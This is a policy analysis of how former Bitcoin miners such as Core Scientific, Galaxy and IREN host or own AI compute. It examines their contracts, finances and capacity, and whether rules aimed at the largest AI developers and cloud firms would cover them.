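Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018 to make use of waste gas from oil wells. These wells often bring up natural gas along with the oil, and producers usually burn it off in a flare if there is no pipeline nearby. Crusoe took generators and containers of Bitcoin machines to the wells and ran the machines on the gas. That works for mining, but a large AI cluster needs far more power in one place than a typical well can supply.

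Crusoe began renting out GPUs while it was still mining. In March 2025 it announced the sale of its Bitcoin business, including the equipment at the wells, to NYDIG, a Bitcoin financial services company. So Crusoe, like CoreWeave, did not build its AI business by converting its old mines.

It had started construction at Abilene in June 2024, nine months before that sale. Several companies share the roles there:

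- Lancium, a Texas energy company, owns the land and developed the campus's power supply.
- Crusoe builds and operates the data center buildings, which it owns jointly with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. In May 2025 the partners put their total funding for the project at about $15 billion.
- Oracle leases the buildings and runs the chips as cloud operator. Epoch AI lists it as the chip owner.
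- OpenAI uses the chips.

Crusoe therefore fills part of the site owner's role at Abilene, one of the world's largest AI sites, but it does not own the chips, operate the cloud or develop the AI there. It acts as a cloud operator only in a separate business, where it sells time on its own GPUs.

### What today's Bitcoin miners have

Bitcoin miners have the power connections that CoreWeave had to rent, and several have signed large customers. But most of those customers bring their own chips. A lease helps a former miner borrow money for a building, but it gives the miner no GPUs and little experience running them.

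Buying the GPUs costs much more, at $3 billion to $4 billion for a 100 MW site by Khan's figures. Borrowing that much at CoreWeave's average rate of 7.9% would cost $240 million to $320 million a year in interest. At 16%, the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds, the interest would be $480 million to $640 million. Harper's figure of more than $10 million in revenue per megawatt implies over $1 billion a year for the site, so interest at the higher rate could take around half of revenue, before electricity, staff and the falling value of the chips. A former miner without a strong customer would struggle to borrow on CoreWeave's terms, and new debt is expensive even for CoreWeave.

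High rental prices currently make the risk of buying chips easier to take. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave's managers said prices rose about 25% in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter, with larger increases for some older GPUs. That helps anyone who already owns chips, but it may also tempt former miners to buy just before supply catches up and prices fall.

A miner that wants to sell to many small customers probably lacks software skill more than anything else, because those customers expect the cloud operator to provide the tools and fix the faults. Software skill matters less when the miner has a single large tenant, since a leading AI developer can supply much of the software itself. CoreWeave mostly rents out whole clusters for fixed terms. A former miner with one leading AI developer as its customer could support a large training run without first building a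 cloud business as broad as CoreWeave's.

Access to chips is harder to judge from outside. Nvidia still has reason to want more buyers, and the miners IREN and HIVE have obtained GPUs. But Nvidia invested in CoreWeave as well as selling it chips, and it is unlikely to invest in every miner that asks.

For most Bitcoin miners, Crusoe's role at Abilene is therefore a closer model than CoreWeave's business. That role requires construction finance and a creditworthy tenant, which miners can get more easily than several billion dollars' worth of GPUs.

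### When a list of major operators would have missed them

At the end of 2022, CoreWeave had three data centers and $16 million in revenue, too little for anyone to have considered it a major AI operator. Its status was less clear a year later, when it had 70 MW of power across ten data centers. At nearly 800 H100s per megawatt, that could have run at most about 56,000 of these chips, in theory enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But the data centers averaged only 7 MW each, so probably none of them could have done this alone.

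By the end of 2024, CoreWeave was running more than 250,000 GPUs. If all had been H100s working together at 35% utilisation, they could have performed 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, when no released model had passed 10^26. The real figure was lower because the fleet included older chips and was spread across 32 data centers, which could not easily have worked as one. Even so, CoreWeave clearly belonged on the list by then. A list made at the end of 2023 from revenue or the size of individual sites would have been out of date within a year.

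The earliest sign of CoreWeave's rapid growth was in its contracts. At the end of 2023, customers had committed to pay it $9.9 billion, 43 times its revenue for that year. Outsiders could not see this in published accounts because CoreWeave was private and did not make its stock market filing public until March 2025. A regulator with the power to request contracts could have seen the growth coming more than a year before one that relied on public accounts learned of it.

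The word "hyperscaler" would also have left it unclear whether a rule covered CoreWeave. CoreWeave called itself "the AI Hyperscaler" in its 2025 prospectus, then named hyperscalers as its main competitors in its next annual report. A rule that uses the term needs to define it by size.

Whether the list would need to include Crusoe depends on whether it covers hosts, chip owners or developers. Crusoe had not begun building at Abilene at the start of 2024, but by November 2026 the campus held about a million H100-equivalents, so a list of companies hosting large AI sites would have needed to add Crusoe between those dates. A list of chip owners would have needed Oracle instead, and a regime limited to Amazon, Microsoft and Google would leave Oracle out. Almost any list of leading developers, however, would include OpenAI.

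## Core Scientific and Galaxy: sites that house CoreWeave's chips

CoreWeave rents its data centers, and two of its landlords, Core Scientific and Galaxy, are former Bitcoin miners. On 30 September 2026, Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 485 MW. Epoch AI expected the first AI building at Galaxy's Helios campus in Texas, another 132 MW, to be full by the end of August. If it was, the two landlords hosted roughly a third of CoreWeave's active power capacity. The former miners provide colocation, and CoreWeave owns and runs the chips.

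### From bankruptcy to a 590 MW contract

Core Scientific started in 2017 and built large sites for its own mining machines and those of other companies. High electricity prices hurt it badly in 2022, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). It filed for bankruptcy protection that December, after the price of bitcoin had fallen sharply, and came out in January 2024.

In February 2024, a month after Core Scientific's bankruptcy ended, CoreWeave agreed to rent 16 MW from it in Austin, Texas. Core Scientific had previously housed CoreWeave's GPUs from 2019 to 2022. In June 2024 the two companies signed a 12-year contract for about 200 MW, which Core Scientific expected to bring in more than $3.5 billion. CoreWeave then used its options to take more space, and by early 2025 it had about 590 MW under contract.

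CoreWeave had little competition for this power at first. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald, said CoreWeave was the only company aggressively taking up miners' capacity (Weiss, 2025, *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*). He said hyperscalers take longer to vet suppliers and may have doubted that miners could turn simple sheds into proper AI data centers.

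### Who pays for what

CoreWeave supplies the chips and has also paid for most of the construction. When CoreWeave contracted for another 70 MW at Denton, Texas, in early 2025, Core Scientific agreed to pay $104 million of the construction cost, about $1.5 million per megawatt, and CoreWeave agreed to pay the rest. If construction cost the $7 million to $8 million per megawatt that Khan gave for TeraWulf's buildings, CoreWeave's share was around $6 million per megawatt.

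CoreWeave agreed to put up $180 million for an earlier expansion and get it back as a credit against its fees, according to CryptoSlate. This was in effect a loan to its landlord. In the fourth quarter of 2025, CoreWeave funded $226.2 million of the $279.2 million that Core Scientific spent on construction and equipment.

Once a hall is ready, CoreWeave pays a fee based on its capacity, plus the electricity bill. In the second quarter of 2026, Core Scientific (2026) received $98.8 million in fees and $35.1 million for power, exactly what the power cost. CoreWeave therefore bears the risk of higher electricity prices. According to Core Scientific's annual report, large colocation contracts often require tenants to pay for their capacity whether or not they use it.

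The June 2024 contract is worth about $1.5 million per megawatt a year. The company estimated that the 485 MW it was billing for in September 2026 would bring in more than $700 million a year, or slightly over $1.4 million per megawatt. CoreWeave was earning roughly $9 million per megawatt a year, so its landlord gets about a sixth of what CoreWeave charges for the computing. CoreWeave has to pay for the chips and the interest on them out of the rest.

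Core Scientific has also borrowed against the contract, selling $3.3 billion of bonds backed by CoreWeave's payments at 7.75% interest (MarketBeat, *Core Scientific Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Interest comes to about $256 million a year. CoreWeave's payments go into a lockbox, an account from which bondholders are paid first. If CoreWeave stopped paying, Core Scientific would still have the buildings and the debt, but the chips would belong to CoreWeave or its lenders.

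### How fast the sites have come online

Core Scientific used to report how much power it had "energized", meaning the electricity was on. As of its 2 March 2026 earnings call, it had energized about 350 MW but was billing for only about 200 MW, according to MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The landlord still has to test the cooling and backup equipment after the power comes on, before the tenant accepts the hall. Core Scientific has since reported billed capacity instead, which is a better guide to what it has delivered.

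| Date in 2026 | Power billed to CoreWeave |
|---|---|
| 2 March | nearly 200 MW |
| 6 May | 243 MW |
| 30 June | 395 MW |
| Mid-July | 437 MW |
| 30 September | 485 MW |

*Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that about 100 MW more was in testing in early November. The second phase at Dalton, Georgia, is due by early 2027, when Core Scientific expects to have delivered the full 590 MW. The company met its May forecast of more than 450 MW by the end of summer.

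Progress at individual sites was less even. By the end of 2025, Core Scientific had delivered 67 of the 262 MW planned for CoreWeave at Denton, the largest site. Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*, a machine-written summary of the call, reports that in March 2026 one part of the campus was running at 90 MW and another had just energized its first hall, of 41 MW. At the density of Helios, the finished campus would hold over 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run about as large as the largest in 2026.

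Dalton's first phase is much smaller, at 30 MW. Core Scientific had handed over all of it by May 2026, along with 65 MW at Marble, North Carolina, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Core Scientific, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Epoch AI's data put Dalton at about 28 MW of IT power and 32,000 H100-equivalents. On the cautious assumptions used earlier (16-bit precision and 35% utilisation), those chips would take about 104 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, the legal threshold. A three-month training run at even one of Core Scientific's smaller sites would therefore nearly reach it.

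Core Scientific was still testing the 70 MW first phase at Muskogee, Oklahoma, in March 2026, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350MW, Secures 590MW CoreWeave Build for Early 2027 Completion*, another machine-written summary. The summary also describes the Muskogee and Georgia campuses as greenfield, or new construction, whereas Denton and Marble are expansions of existing sites. CoreWeave's contract therefore covers some new sites as well as converted mines.

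Core Scientific's annual report lists late equipment, builders' failures, bad weather and tenants' mid-project design changes among the causes that can delay its projects. Transformers, switchgear, generators and advanced cooling systems can take 12 to 18 months or longer to arrive, and experienced electricians are scarce. A miner's existing grid connection doesn't shorten the wait for either. Core Scientific expects equipment and labor to affect construction times more and more, even though people usually see power as the main bottleneck.

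### Results for the third quarter of 2026

In the third quarter of 2025, Core Scientific's colocation revenue was only $15 million. It rose to $136.7 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $215.4 million in the third, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). The latest figure was about 92% of the company's total revenue. Its income from mining bitcoin for itself fell to $12.3 million, from $57.4 million a year earlier.

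Mining brought in $21.5 million in the second quarter and cost $33.7 million. According to its annual report, the company would continue mining during conversion only to use power it had already committed to buy, or to honor a few contracts with other miners.

Core Scientific's reported third-quarter profit of $1.18 billion is a poor guide to its business. The profit comes from a fall in the value of warrants, which give their holders the right to buy the company's shares at a set price. When the share price falls, the company's liability for the warrants shrinks, and it records a gain even though it has received no cash. Its capital spending of $985.1 million, over four times its colocation revenue, is more informative.

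### The takeover that shareholders rejected

In July 2025 CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion. It would have paid entirely in its own shares, giving 0.1235 of a share for each Core Scientific share. Knoblauch saw the offer as a sign that power was in short supply, and told Weiss that only miners could provide it at that scale.

Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down on 30 October 2025. They doubted that the price reflected the value of the company's land and power, according to The Next Web's *Core Scientific pivots to AMD with 2.5GW AI data-centre pact*. Payment in shares was also a risk because the offer's value would rise and fall with CoreWeave's share price.

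So far the vote looks like a good decision for them. At the closing prices in Ehsan's article for 6 November 2026, 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share was worth $5.73, while a Core Scientific share was worth $11.76. The comparison is rough, because the two companies might have fared differently if they had merged.

A merger would have made CoreWeave the site owner, chip owner and cloud operator at all of Core Scientific's AI sites. CoreWeave would have been paying rent to itself on contracts that Core Scientific valued at more than $10 billion in total. This would have considerably eased CoreWeave's lease burden. In November 2025, the company had $34 billion of lease payments scheduled on contracts that had not yet started, according to Fortune (2025).

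CoreWeave would also have gained the mines it had not rented. At the end of 2025, Core Scientific's ten sites had 920 MW of leasable capacity, about 330 MW more than CoreWeave had signed for, and Core Scientific was adding land and power.

The merger would have given regulators a single company to deal with at each site. It would also have removed the separate landlord, who could check CoreWeave's account of what was in the building or cut the power without CoreWeave's help. The vote against the merger also left Core Scientific free to rent its remaining sites to other companies.

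### AMD and an unnamed cloud company

In March 2026 CoreWeave was still Core Scientific's only colocation customer, although Core Scientific had aimed to sign a second by then. It signed two more on 27 July 2026. Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists leases of 377 MW to AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and 152 MW to an unnamed "Neocloud", a newer cloud company that specialises in AI. Both sets of leases run for 15 years, with options for 15 more.

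None of this capacity was running in November 2026. ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026) gives the plan by site:

| Site | Contracted power | Tenant | Planned start, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecos, Texas | 185 MW | AMD | First half of 2027 |
| Hunt County, Texas | 110 MW | AMD | By the end of 2028 |
| Muskogee, Oklahoma | 82 MW | AMD | By the end of 2028 |
| Dalton, Georgia | 120 MW | Unnamed cloud company | By the end of 2028 |
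| Auburn, Alabama | 32 MW | Unnamed cloud company | First half of 2027 |

Pecos is a converted Bitcoin mine. It had 300 MW of grid power for mining, and Core Scientific hopes to expand it to 1.5 GW, VKTR reported. AMD also has the right, until 28 December 2028 and under certain conditions, to lease up to 1,925 MW more from Core Scientific. The 2.5 GW figure in headlines about the deal includes this optional capacity, which is almost four times the amount in the signed leases.

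AMD wants the space for its customers' use of its chips, according to Quartz (2026), so AMD's name on a lease does not identify who will run the chips or which developers will use them. As AMD leases more power, it earns in steps the right to buy up to 30 million Core Scientific shares at $23.47 each. The shares were at $11.76 in early November, so the price would have to double for the right to be worth using.

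In a more unusual arrangement, AMD has "the right, but not the obligation, to cure certain defaults" by the unnamed cloud company, for example by paying its overdue rent. The agreements also set out AMD's obligations after certain more serious defaults, which the filing does not describe. The Next Web calls this credit support, but it may be weaker than a full credit backstop, in which the stronger company promises to cover the rent.

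The same agreements protect AMD's equipment in the cloud company's halls, so AMD may own some of the chips there even though another company will run them.

The 120 MW at Dalton matters most for rules aimed at the largest AI companies. With chips about as efficient as those at Helios, it would be nearly four times the power a developer needs to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The cloud company that contracted for it has not been publicly named. Regulators may already watch that company, but the public can't check this from its landlord's filings.

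### Galaxy's Helios campus

Galaxy, a cryptocurrency company with a Bitcoin mining division, announced its plan to work with CoreWeave in April 2025. Its Helios campus in Afton, Texas, used to be a Bitcoin mine. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave as the owner of the chips there, which are probably Nvidia B200s, and lists OpenAI only as a speculative user.

Epoch AI followed the conversion of the first building in satellite images. The work began around the end of May 2025. By April 2026 the building looked nearly finished from outside, but an image from 17 June still showed construction around it. Epoch allowed two extra months for the remaining work and for CoreWeave to install its chips, so it estimates full operation on 30 August, which would be 15 months after the work began. Core Scientific says a conventional large data center takes 18 to 24 months or longer, though it counts from the choice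 of a site.

Epoch projects that Helios will grow as follows:

| Date | Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2026 | 1 | 132 MW | 160,000 | $5 billion |
| 1 January 2028 | 3 | 396 MW | 479,000 | $15 billion |
| 1 January 2029 | 4 | 528 MW | 638,000 | $20 billion |

The cost is about $38 million per megawatt, which is consistent with Khan's figures for an AI building and its chips together. The last two rows are much less certain than the first because they depend on Galaxy's schedule and on whether CoreWeave can pay for three more buildings full of chips.

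Only the first building at Helios is converted from Galaxy's old bitcoin mine, which also supplied the grid connection. In June 2026, foundations for the second building were going in on newly cleared ground, and three-quarters of the planned IT power will be in ordinary new data center buildings. Galaxy has another 2.7 GW under study, which Epoch does not expect before 2029.

### What a landlord can see and do

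A colocation landlord knows its building very well but knows very little about the computing done inside it. According to Core Scientific's annual report, customers use colocation while "retaining control over their hardware, software and data".

Core Scientific assures its customers of the highest level of security and warns investors that an intruder could steal customers' property, so it is partly responsible for guarding CoreWeave's chips. Its staff look after the power and cooling equipment, so they can probably see roughly how many racks are in use and what kind. The landlord also knows the exact IT power of each hall, which Epoch has to estimate from cooling equipment. A regulator could therefore find out how much computing power a site can hold more accurately from the landlord than from satellite images.

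Core Scientific passes on the cost of electricity, so it also needs to know how much its tenant uses. Detailed meter readings might hint at whether the chips are training a model or serving users, since training draws power more steadily. But this evidence is weak because developers often do both on the same chips. The readings also can't show whose model is running.

The landlord's strongest control is its ability to cut the power to a whole hall, but it can't stop one training run without stopping the other work there. It would also need a good legal reason. Core Scientific warns that customers could sue over interruptions, although its contracts usually limit how much it would owe them.

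Core Scientific's contracts treat a power cut ordered by the grid operator in an emergency as force majeure, an event outside the company's control that excuses it from its duties. The annual report does not mention orders from an AI regulator. A landlord that cut power to comply with such an order might face a claim from its tenant unless the law protected the landlord.

A Texas law of June 2025 creates a second way to switch off large data centers. Sites that draw more than 75 MW and connect after the end of 2025 must install equipment that lets ERCOT, the state's grid operator, disconnect them remotely when the grid is under stress. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, but it shows that a state can require a remote shutdown device at a large data center.

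Of the companies involved, the landlord knows the least about CoreWeave's customers. OpenAI's contract for computing, CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, is between OpenAI and CoreWeave alone, so a landlord such as Galaxy would not learn from its own lease that OpenAI was using the building. CoreWeave itself may see little of what OpenAI does on the servers, because the contract is for a "bare metal" service, which normally means the customer gets whole servers and runs its own software directly on them.

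Public filings do not identify the users of a converted mine. Applied Digital, another former miner, published its August 2025 lease to CoreWeave for one of its buildings, but blacked out parts of the text and left out the schedules. A regulator that wanted to trace those users would have to ask the landlord who the tenant is, then get the customer list from the cloud operator.

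## IREN and the smaller miners that own their GPUs

IREN, a Sydney-based company that used to mine Bitcoin under the name Iris Energy, buys its own GPUs, installs them at its own sites and sells computing on them. Core Scientific and Galaxy, by contrast, rent buildings to CoreWeave and don't own the chips inside. IREN therefore comes closer than most former miners to being a new operator that a targeted regime would miss. But most of its capacity is promised to Microsoft, which any targeted regime would cover, so how much IREN adds to the problem depends on how much capacity it has left for other customers.

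### The Microsoft contract

IREN signed its largest contract, with Microsoft, on 2 November 2025. According to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025), Microsoft will pay about $9.7 billion through 2031 to use dedicated Nvidia GB300 GPUs at Childress, Texas, over an average of five years. The GPUs go into four new liquid-cooled buildings, Horizon 1 to 4, with a combined IT power of about 200 MW. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion Deal With Data Center Firm IREN* (2025) reports that the deal made Microsoft IREN's largest customer.

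An IREN subsidiary agreed to buy the GPUs from Dell for about $5.8 billion, including servers, cabling and software, and IREN guaranteed the payments. Microsoft pays 20% of each stage's value before delivery, about $1.9 billion in all, and gets it back as a credit against its fees after the second year. By August 2026, IREN had borrowed $3.6 billion for the contract at 6% interest, according to The Energy Mag. The loan and prepayments together cover about 95% of the Dell purchase. CoreWeave pays 7.9% interest on average, and IREN's lower rate probably reflects Microsoft's creditworthiness more than its own.

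IREN still carries the risk of delay. Microsoft can end the contract if IREN misses the agreed delivery dates and doesn't fix the problem within a set period. IREN would then still owe the debt and have no customer for tens of thousands of GPUs.

The order is for 76,000 GPUs in four batches of 19,000, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision, so each building, with one batch, should hold about 48,000 H100-equivalents. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes 37,000, so a single building could do it in about 70 days. All four buildings would have around 190,000, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision if fast links connect them. That is about as large as the largest training runs of 2026.

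One Microsoft executive, Jonathan Tinter, said in the announcement that the two companies were delivering infrastructure "for our customers", which suggests that Microsoft may resell some of the computing. If so, two cloud operators, IREN and Microsoft, are between the building and the AI developer, and IREN would not necessarily know who the developer is.

A targeted regime would reach these chips through Microsoft if it regulated how the largest cloud companies use computing power, but it would miss them if it only tracked chip sales to those companies, because Dell sold the chips to IREN.

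### Renting out bare machines and running a managed cloud

The Microsoft deal is a "bare metal" contract like OpenAI's with CoreWeave, so Microsoft runs its own software on the servers. IREN's second large contract is for a managed cloud service instead. In May 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay about $3.4 billion over five years for the service, which uses about 60 MW at Childress. Nvidia will use it for internal work, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

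A managed service needs software that IREN did not have. IREN agreed to buy Mirantis, a company with 650 employees whose platform sets up and monitors clusters, according to MarketBeat (2026). The software has to schedule jobs, manage customers' accounts, monitor the machines and bill for their use, according to ChainCatcher's *AIDC, computing power leasing, and cloud* (2026), an investment analysis of the former miners.

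In a managed cluster, a customer typically submits a job, such as a request for 4,000 GPUs for two weeks. A scheduler finds free machines, starts the customer's program on them and restarts it if something fails. The operator's records show which account ran the job, on how many GPUs and for how long. When a customer rents bare machines, it runs the scheduler itself, so the customer keeps those records.

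| | Colocation | Bare machines | Managed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The tenant | The operator | The operator |
| Who assigns jobs to chips | The tenant | The customer | Usually the operator |
| What the host or operator can normally see | Power use, racks in place | Also faults, temperatures and network traffic volumes | Also accounts, job sizes and running times |
| What it can shut off | A hall or a rack | Individual servers | A single job or account |

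The difference matters for any rule based on the size of a training run. A managed operator can work out the most computing a job could have done from the number of GPUs and the running time. For example, a job that ran on 15,000 GB300s for 90 days could have reached about 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. An operator of bare machines knows how many servers a customer rents, but not whether the customer is using them to train one model, train twenty or answer users' questions.

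Job records are better evidence than power readings, but a customer who wanted to hide a run could still make them misleading, for example by dividing the run among several jobs or accounts. A large customer may also insist on having a whole cluster and running its own scheduler on it. Even an operator that provides a managed service doesn't usually see the model or the data.

IREN seems to book its Microsoft contract as a lease, which suggests that Microsoft decides how the GPUs in Horizon 1 are used, even though IREN owns them. A lease is the accounting treatment for a deal in which the customer controls the use of a specific asset. In the third quarter of 2026, IREN reported $135 million of AI revenue from services and $65 million from leases, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). Microsoft had accepted Horizon 1 by 13 August. A quarter of the Microsoft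 contract is worth about $485 million a year, or $65 million for the seven weeks to the end of September, which matches the reported lease revenue.

The extra money for managing a cluster looks small so far. ChainCatcher puts the annual price per megawatt of IT power at $9.7 million for the Microsoft contract and $11.3 million for Nvidia's, against an average of $1.78 million in 15 colocation contracts. Owning the chips therefore brings in more than five times as much per megawatt as colocation, and the Nvidia contract, which adds the software, brings in 17% more than Microsoft's. Some of that 17% may reflect rising prices, since Nvidia signed six months after Microsoft. If large customers would rather run their own software, operators like IREN have little financial reason to insist on a service that would let them see more.

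### GPUs installed and GPUs ordered

IREN has announced far more capacity than it runs. On 30 September 2026 it had 93 MW of IT power in operation, up from 41 MW three months earlier, and nearly all of the increase came from Horizon 1.

| GPUs | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet already bought by November 2025 | about 23,000 | Probably all running |
| Horizon 1 | about 19,000 | Accepted by Microsoft in August 2026 |
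| Horizon 2 to 4 | about 57,000 | Not in service on 30 September 2026 |
| Mackenzie and Canal Flats, Canada | about 40,000 | Planned in November 2025; sites under construction a year later |

The first and last rows come from AllMind's *IREN Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. IREN was running roughly 42,000 GPUs at the end of September 2026, if its older fleet was fully installed. In May it had set a target of 150,000 by the end of the year. By November it had also ordered GPUs for about another 300 MW. That would be over 110,000 more GPUs at the Horizon buildings' number of chips per megawatt, though newer chips may each draw more power.

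The land and power go much further. IREN's *Childress*, a page on its website, lists these sites as of late 2026:

| Site | Location | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childress | Texas | 750 MW | Horizon 1 running, more under construction |
| Prince George | British Columbia | 50 MW | AI capacity under construction |
| Mackenzie | British Columbia | 80 MW | AI capacity under construction |
| Canal Flats | British Columbia | 30 MW | AI capacity under construction |
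| Sweetwater | Texas | 2,000 MW | Under construction |
| Oklahoma | Oklahoma | 1,600 MW | In development |
| Bundey | South Australia | 800 MW | Planned |
| Badajoz | Spain | 300 MW | Planned |

These figures are for total site power, including cooling, and add up to 5,610 MW. IREN's AI computers were using about 2% of that at the end of September, assuming, as Epoch AI does, 1.4 MW of total power for each megawatt of IT power. IREN also advertises a pipeline of more than 35 GW, but it has not signed grid agreements for any of it, so the pipeline is weak evidence of what the company will build.

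IREN's Sweetwater site could change the company's standing most. Filled with current chips, it would hold between 1.4 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Colossus 2, the largest AI site in November 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Land and Expand* describes Sweetwater as the planned flagship of a partnership in which IREN would install up to 5 GW of Nvidia-designed infrastructure over time. IREN has not bought the chips for this buildout.

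IREN cannot pay to build Sweetwater and fill it with GPUs alone. Its finance chief has put the cost of a liquid-cooled site at roughly $60 million per megawatt, a third of it for the building and two-thirds for the GPUs. At that price, Sweetwater would cost about $86 billion. IREN had $5.8 billion in cash at the end of September, some of it restricted, and still needed to raise $6 billion of the $15 billion it planned to spend by the following June.

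Nvidia could gain from this expansion because it received the right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each. It earns that right in steps as IREN installs up to 600,000 GPUs, about 14 times the number IREN seems to have running. The shares closed at $21.64 on 6 November 2026, so the price would have to more than triple before Nvidia could profit from using the right. Nvidia is IREN's supplier, customer and possible shareholder, much as it is for CoreWeave.

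### A strong quarter and a late delivery

IREN's AI cloud revenue was $33.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, $71 million in the second and $200 million in the third. Its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million between the second and third quarters, according to NewsBTC's *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple* (2026). AI therefore accounted for about 88% of the third-quarter revenue IREN announced on 5 November.

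The company still lost $263 million that quarter. It reports a gross margin of 86% on its AI business, but NewsBTC points out that this excludes depreciation and financing, which are both large for a company that owns its chips. Microsoft's fees come to about $1.94 billion a year, and writing off $5.8 billion of equipment over the five-year contract would use up 60% of that before interest or the cost of the buildings.

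IREN is also running late. In August IREN (2026) expected to hand over Horizon 2, 3 and 4 by the end of the year. It was aiming for more than $4 billion in annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) by the same date. In November it moved that target to January 2027 and warned that it could slip to the end of February. It attributed the delay to a design change requested by a customer and the timing of supplier deliveries.

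Annualized revenue was $1 billion at the end of September, so it would have to quadruple in four or five months. IREN has shown that it can build quickly, getting the GPU cluster at Horizon 1 working 14 months after breaking ground there in June 2025. But bringing several buildings into service at once is harder than finishing one, and another delay would not be surprising. If IREN caused a long enough delay, Microsoft could walk away from a building. That would probably be the fastest way for a cluster of 48,000 H100-equivalents to go to a customer nobody had planned for.

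### What is left for other customers

On 30 September 2026 Microsoft was using 50 of IREN's 93 MW, or 54%. Its share will probably rise before it falls. IREN's target for this stage of expansion is 480 MW of total power, or about 340 MW of IT power on Epoch's assumption. Microsoft has contracted for 200 MW of that IT power. If Nvidia's 60 MW belongs to the same stage, the two companies will have about three-quarters of it.

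Contracted future revenue is spread a little more widely:

| Customer | Contracted revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $9.6 billion | 47% |
| Nvidia | $3.4 billion | 17% |
| AI developers, frontier labs and resellers | $7.2 billion | 36% |

On its August 2026 earnings call, transcribed in *IREN Limited*, IREN named some of the companies in the last row: Cohere, Prometheus, Perplexity, Figure AI, Fal AI and Higgsfield AI. It also mentioned a "leading frontier AI lab" that it could not yet identify. Cohere trains language models, Perplexity runs an AI search engine and Figure AI makes humanoid robots. Few of these companies would appear on a short list of the largest AI developers.

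IREN has disclosed less about its newer customers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares five of the company's announcements over a year. For Microsoft, IREN filed the contract and gave the customer, value and size. It gave the same three details for Nvidia in a press release. In July 2026 it announced $2.8 billion of contracts with a group of AI developers, but left one unnamed and gave no figure for each. Announcements in August and November gave neither the customer's name nor the size. Anyone using public documents to keep a list of frontier-scale users would know most about Microsoft, which needs monitoring least.

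The revenue figures still allow a rough estimate of the smaller customers' capacity. IREN's finance chief said five-year contracts in the latest quarter were priced at about $17 million per megawatt a year, and older contracts were cheaper. At $10 million to $17 million, $7.2 billion pays for about 85 to 145 MW over five years. A cluster of 37,000 H100-equivalents needs 31 MW at the density of Helios or 39 MW at that of the Horizon buildings, so the smaller customers' capacity could hold at least two clusters of that size.

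It is unclear whether any one of them has such a cluster. The July contracts would cover about 33 to 56 MW shared among several developers, so probably none of them has enough unless one took most of the total. That leaves at most $4.4 billion, or 52 to 88 MW, for everyone else, including the unnamed frontier lab. That lab could well have a large enough cluster, but if IREN can fairly call it a leading frontier lab, it is probably already on a regulator's list.

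On Epoch's assumption, Mackenzie would have about 57 MW of IT power once converted, enough for a cluster above the mark. Prince George would have 36 MW, which is borderline, and Canal Flats would have 21 MW, which is too little on its own. Each site could support a large training run only if IREN gave nearly all of it to one customer and linked the chips well enough to train one model. At Childress, Microsoft and Nvidia are taking up much of the new capacity.

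Most would-be customers could not afford IREN's terms. Its recent contracts have required customers to pay 45 to 90% of the cost of the GPUs in advance, which for a 40 MW cluster would be about $700 million to $1.4 billion, using the finance chief's figure for GPU costs. A short rental would require less money. IREN signed one after September at $40 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, 40 MW for 90 days would cost about $400 million, which a well-funded start-up or a government could afford. However, IREN has not disclosed how large or how short that contract was, and it may not be willing to rent out a whole cluster for three months.

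IREN said in August that its 2026 capacity was "largely sold out", according to Pulse 2.0's *IREN*, so it has little to rent for now. The next 300 MW matters more because, with current chips, it would provide nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for one customer to match the largest training runs of 2026. If IREN splits that capacity among a dozen customers, it will remain a mid-sized cloud company with one very large client. If it sells most of it to a developer not usually counted among the largest AI companies, rules aimed at those companies would have the gap their critics worry about. IREN makes that choice in private negotiations, and its recent announcements suggest that the public might not learn the customer's name.

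### HIVE, Bitdeer and Northern Data

Three smaller companies with roots in mining also own GPUs, and all three have their main AI business outside the United States. That makes them harder for American rules to reach, but they have far fewer chips than IREN.

HIVE, a listed company, runs its GPU cloud through a Canadian subsidiary, BUZZ HPC. Like CoreWeave, it mined Ethereum on GPUs before the Merge, so it had experience running them before AI demand took off. At the end of 2025 it had thousands of GPUs, many of them older than the H100. ChainCatcher calls its cloud business relatively mature but counts only about 50 MW of power in North America that HIVE could use for AI. If the 50 MW includes cooling, it would support about 43,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those at Helios. To reach the 37,000 mark, HIVE would have to fill almost all of that power with new chips in one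 place for one customer.

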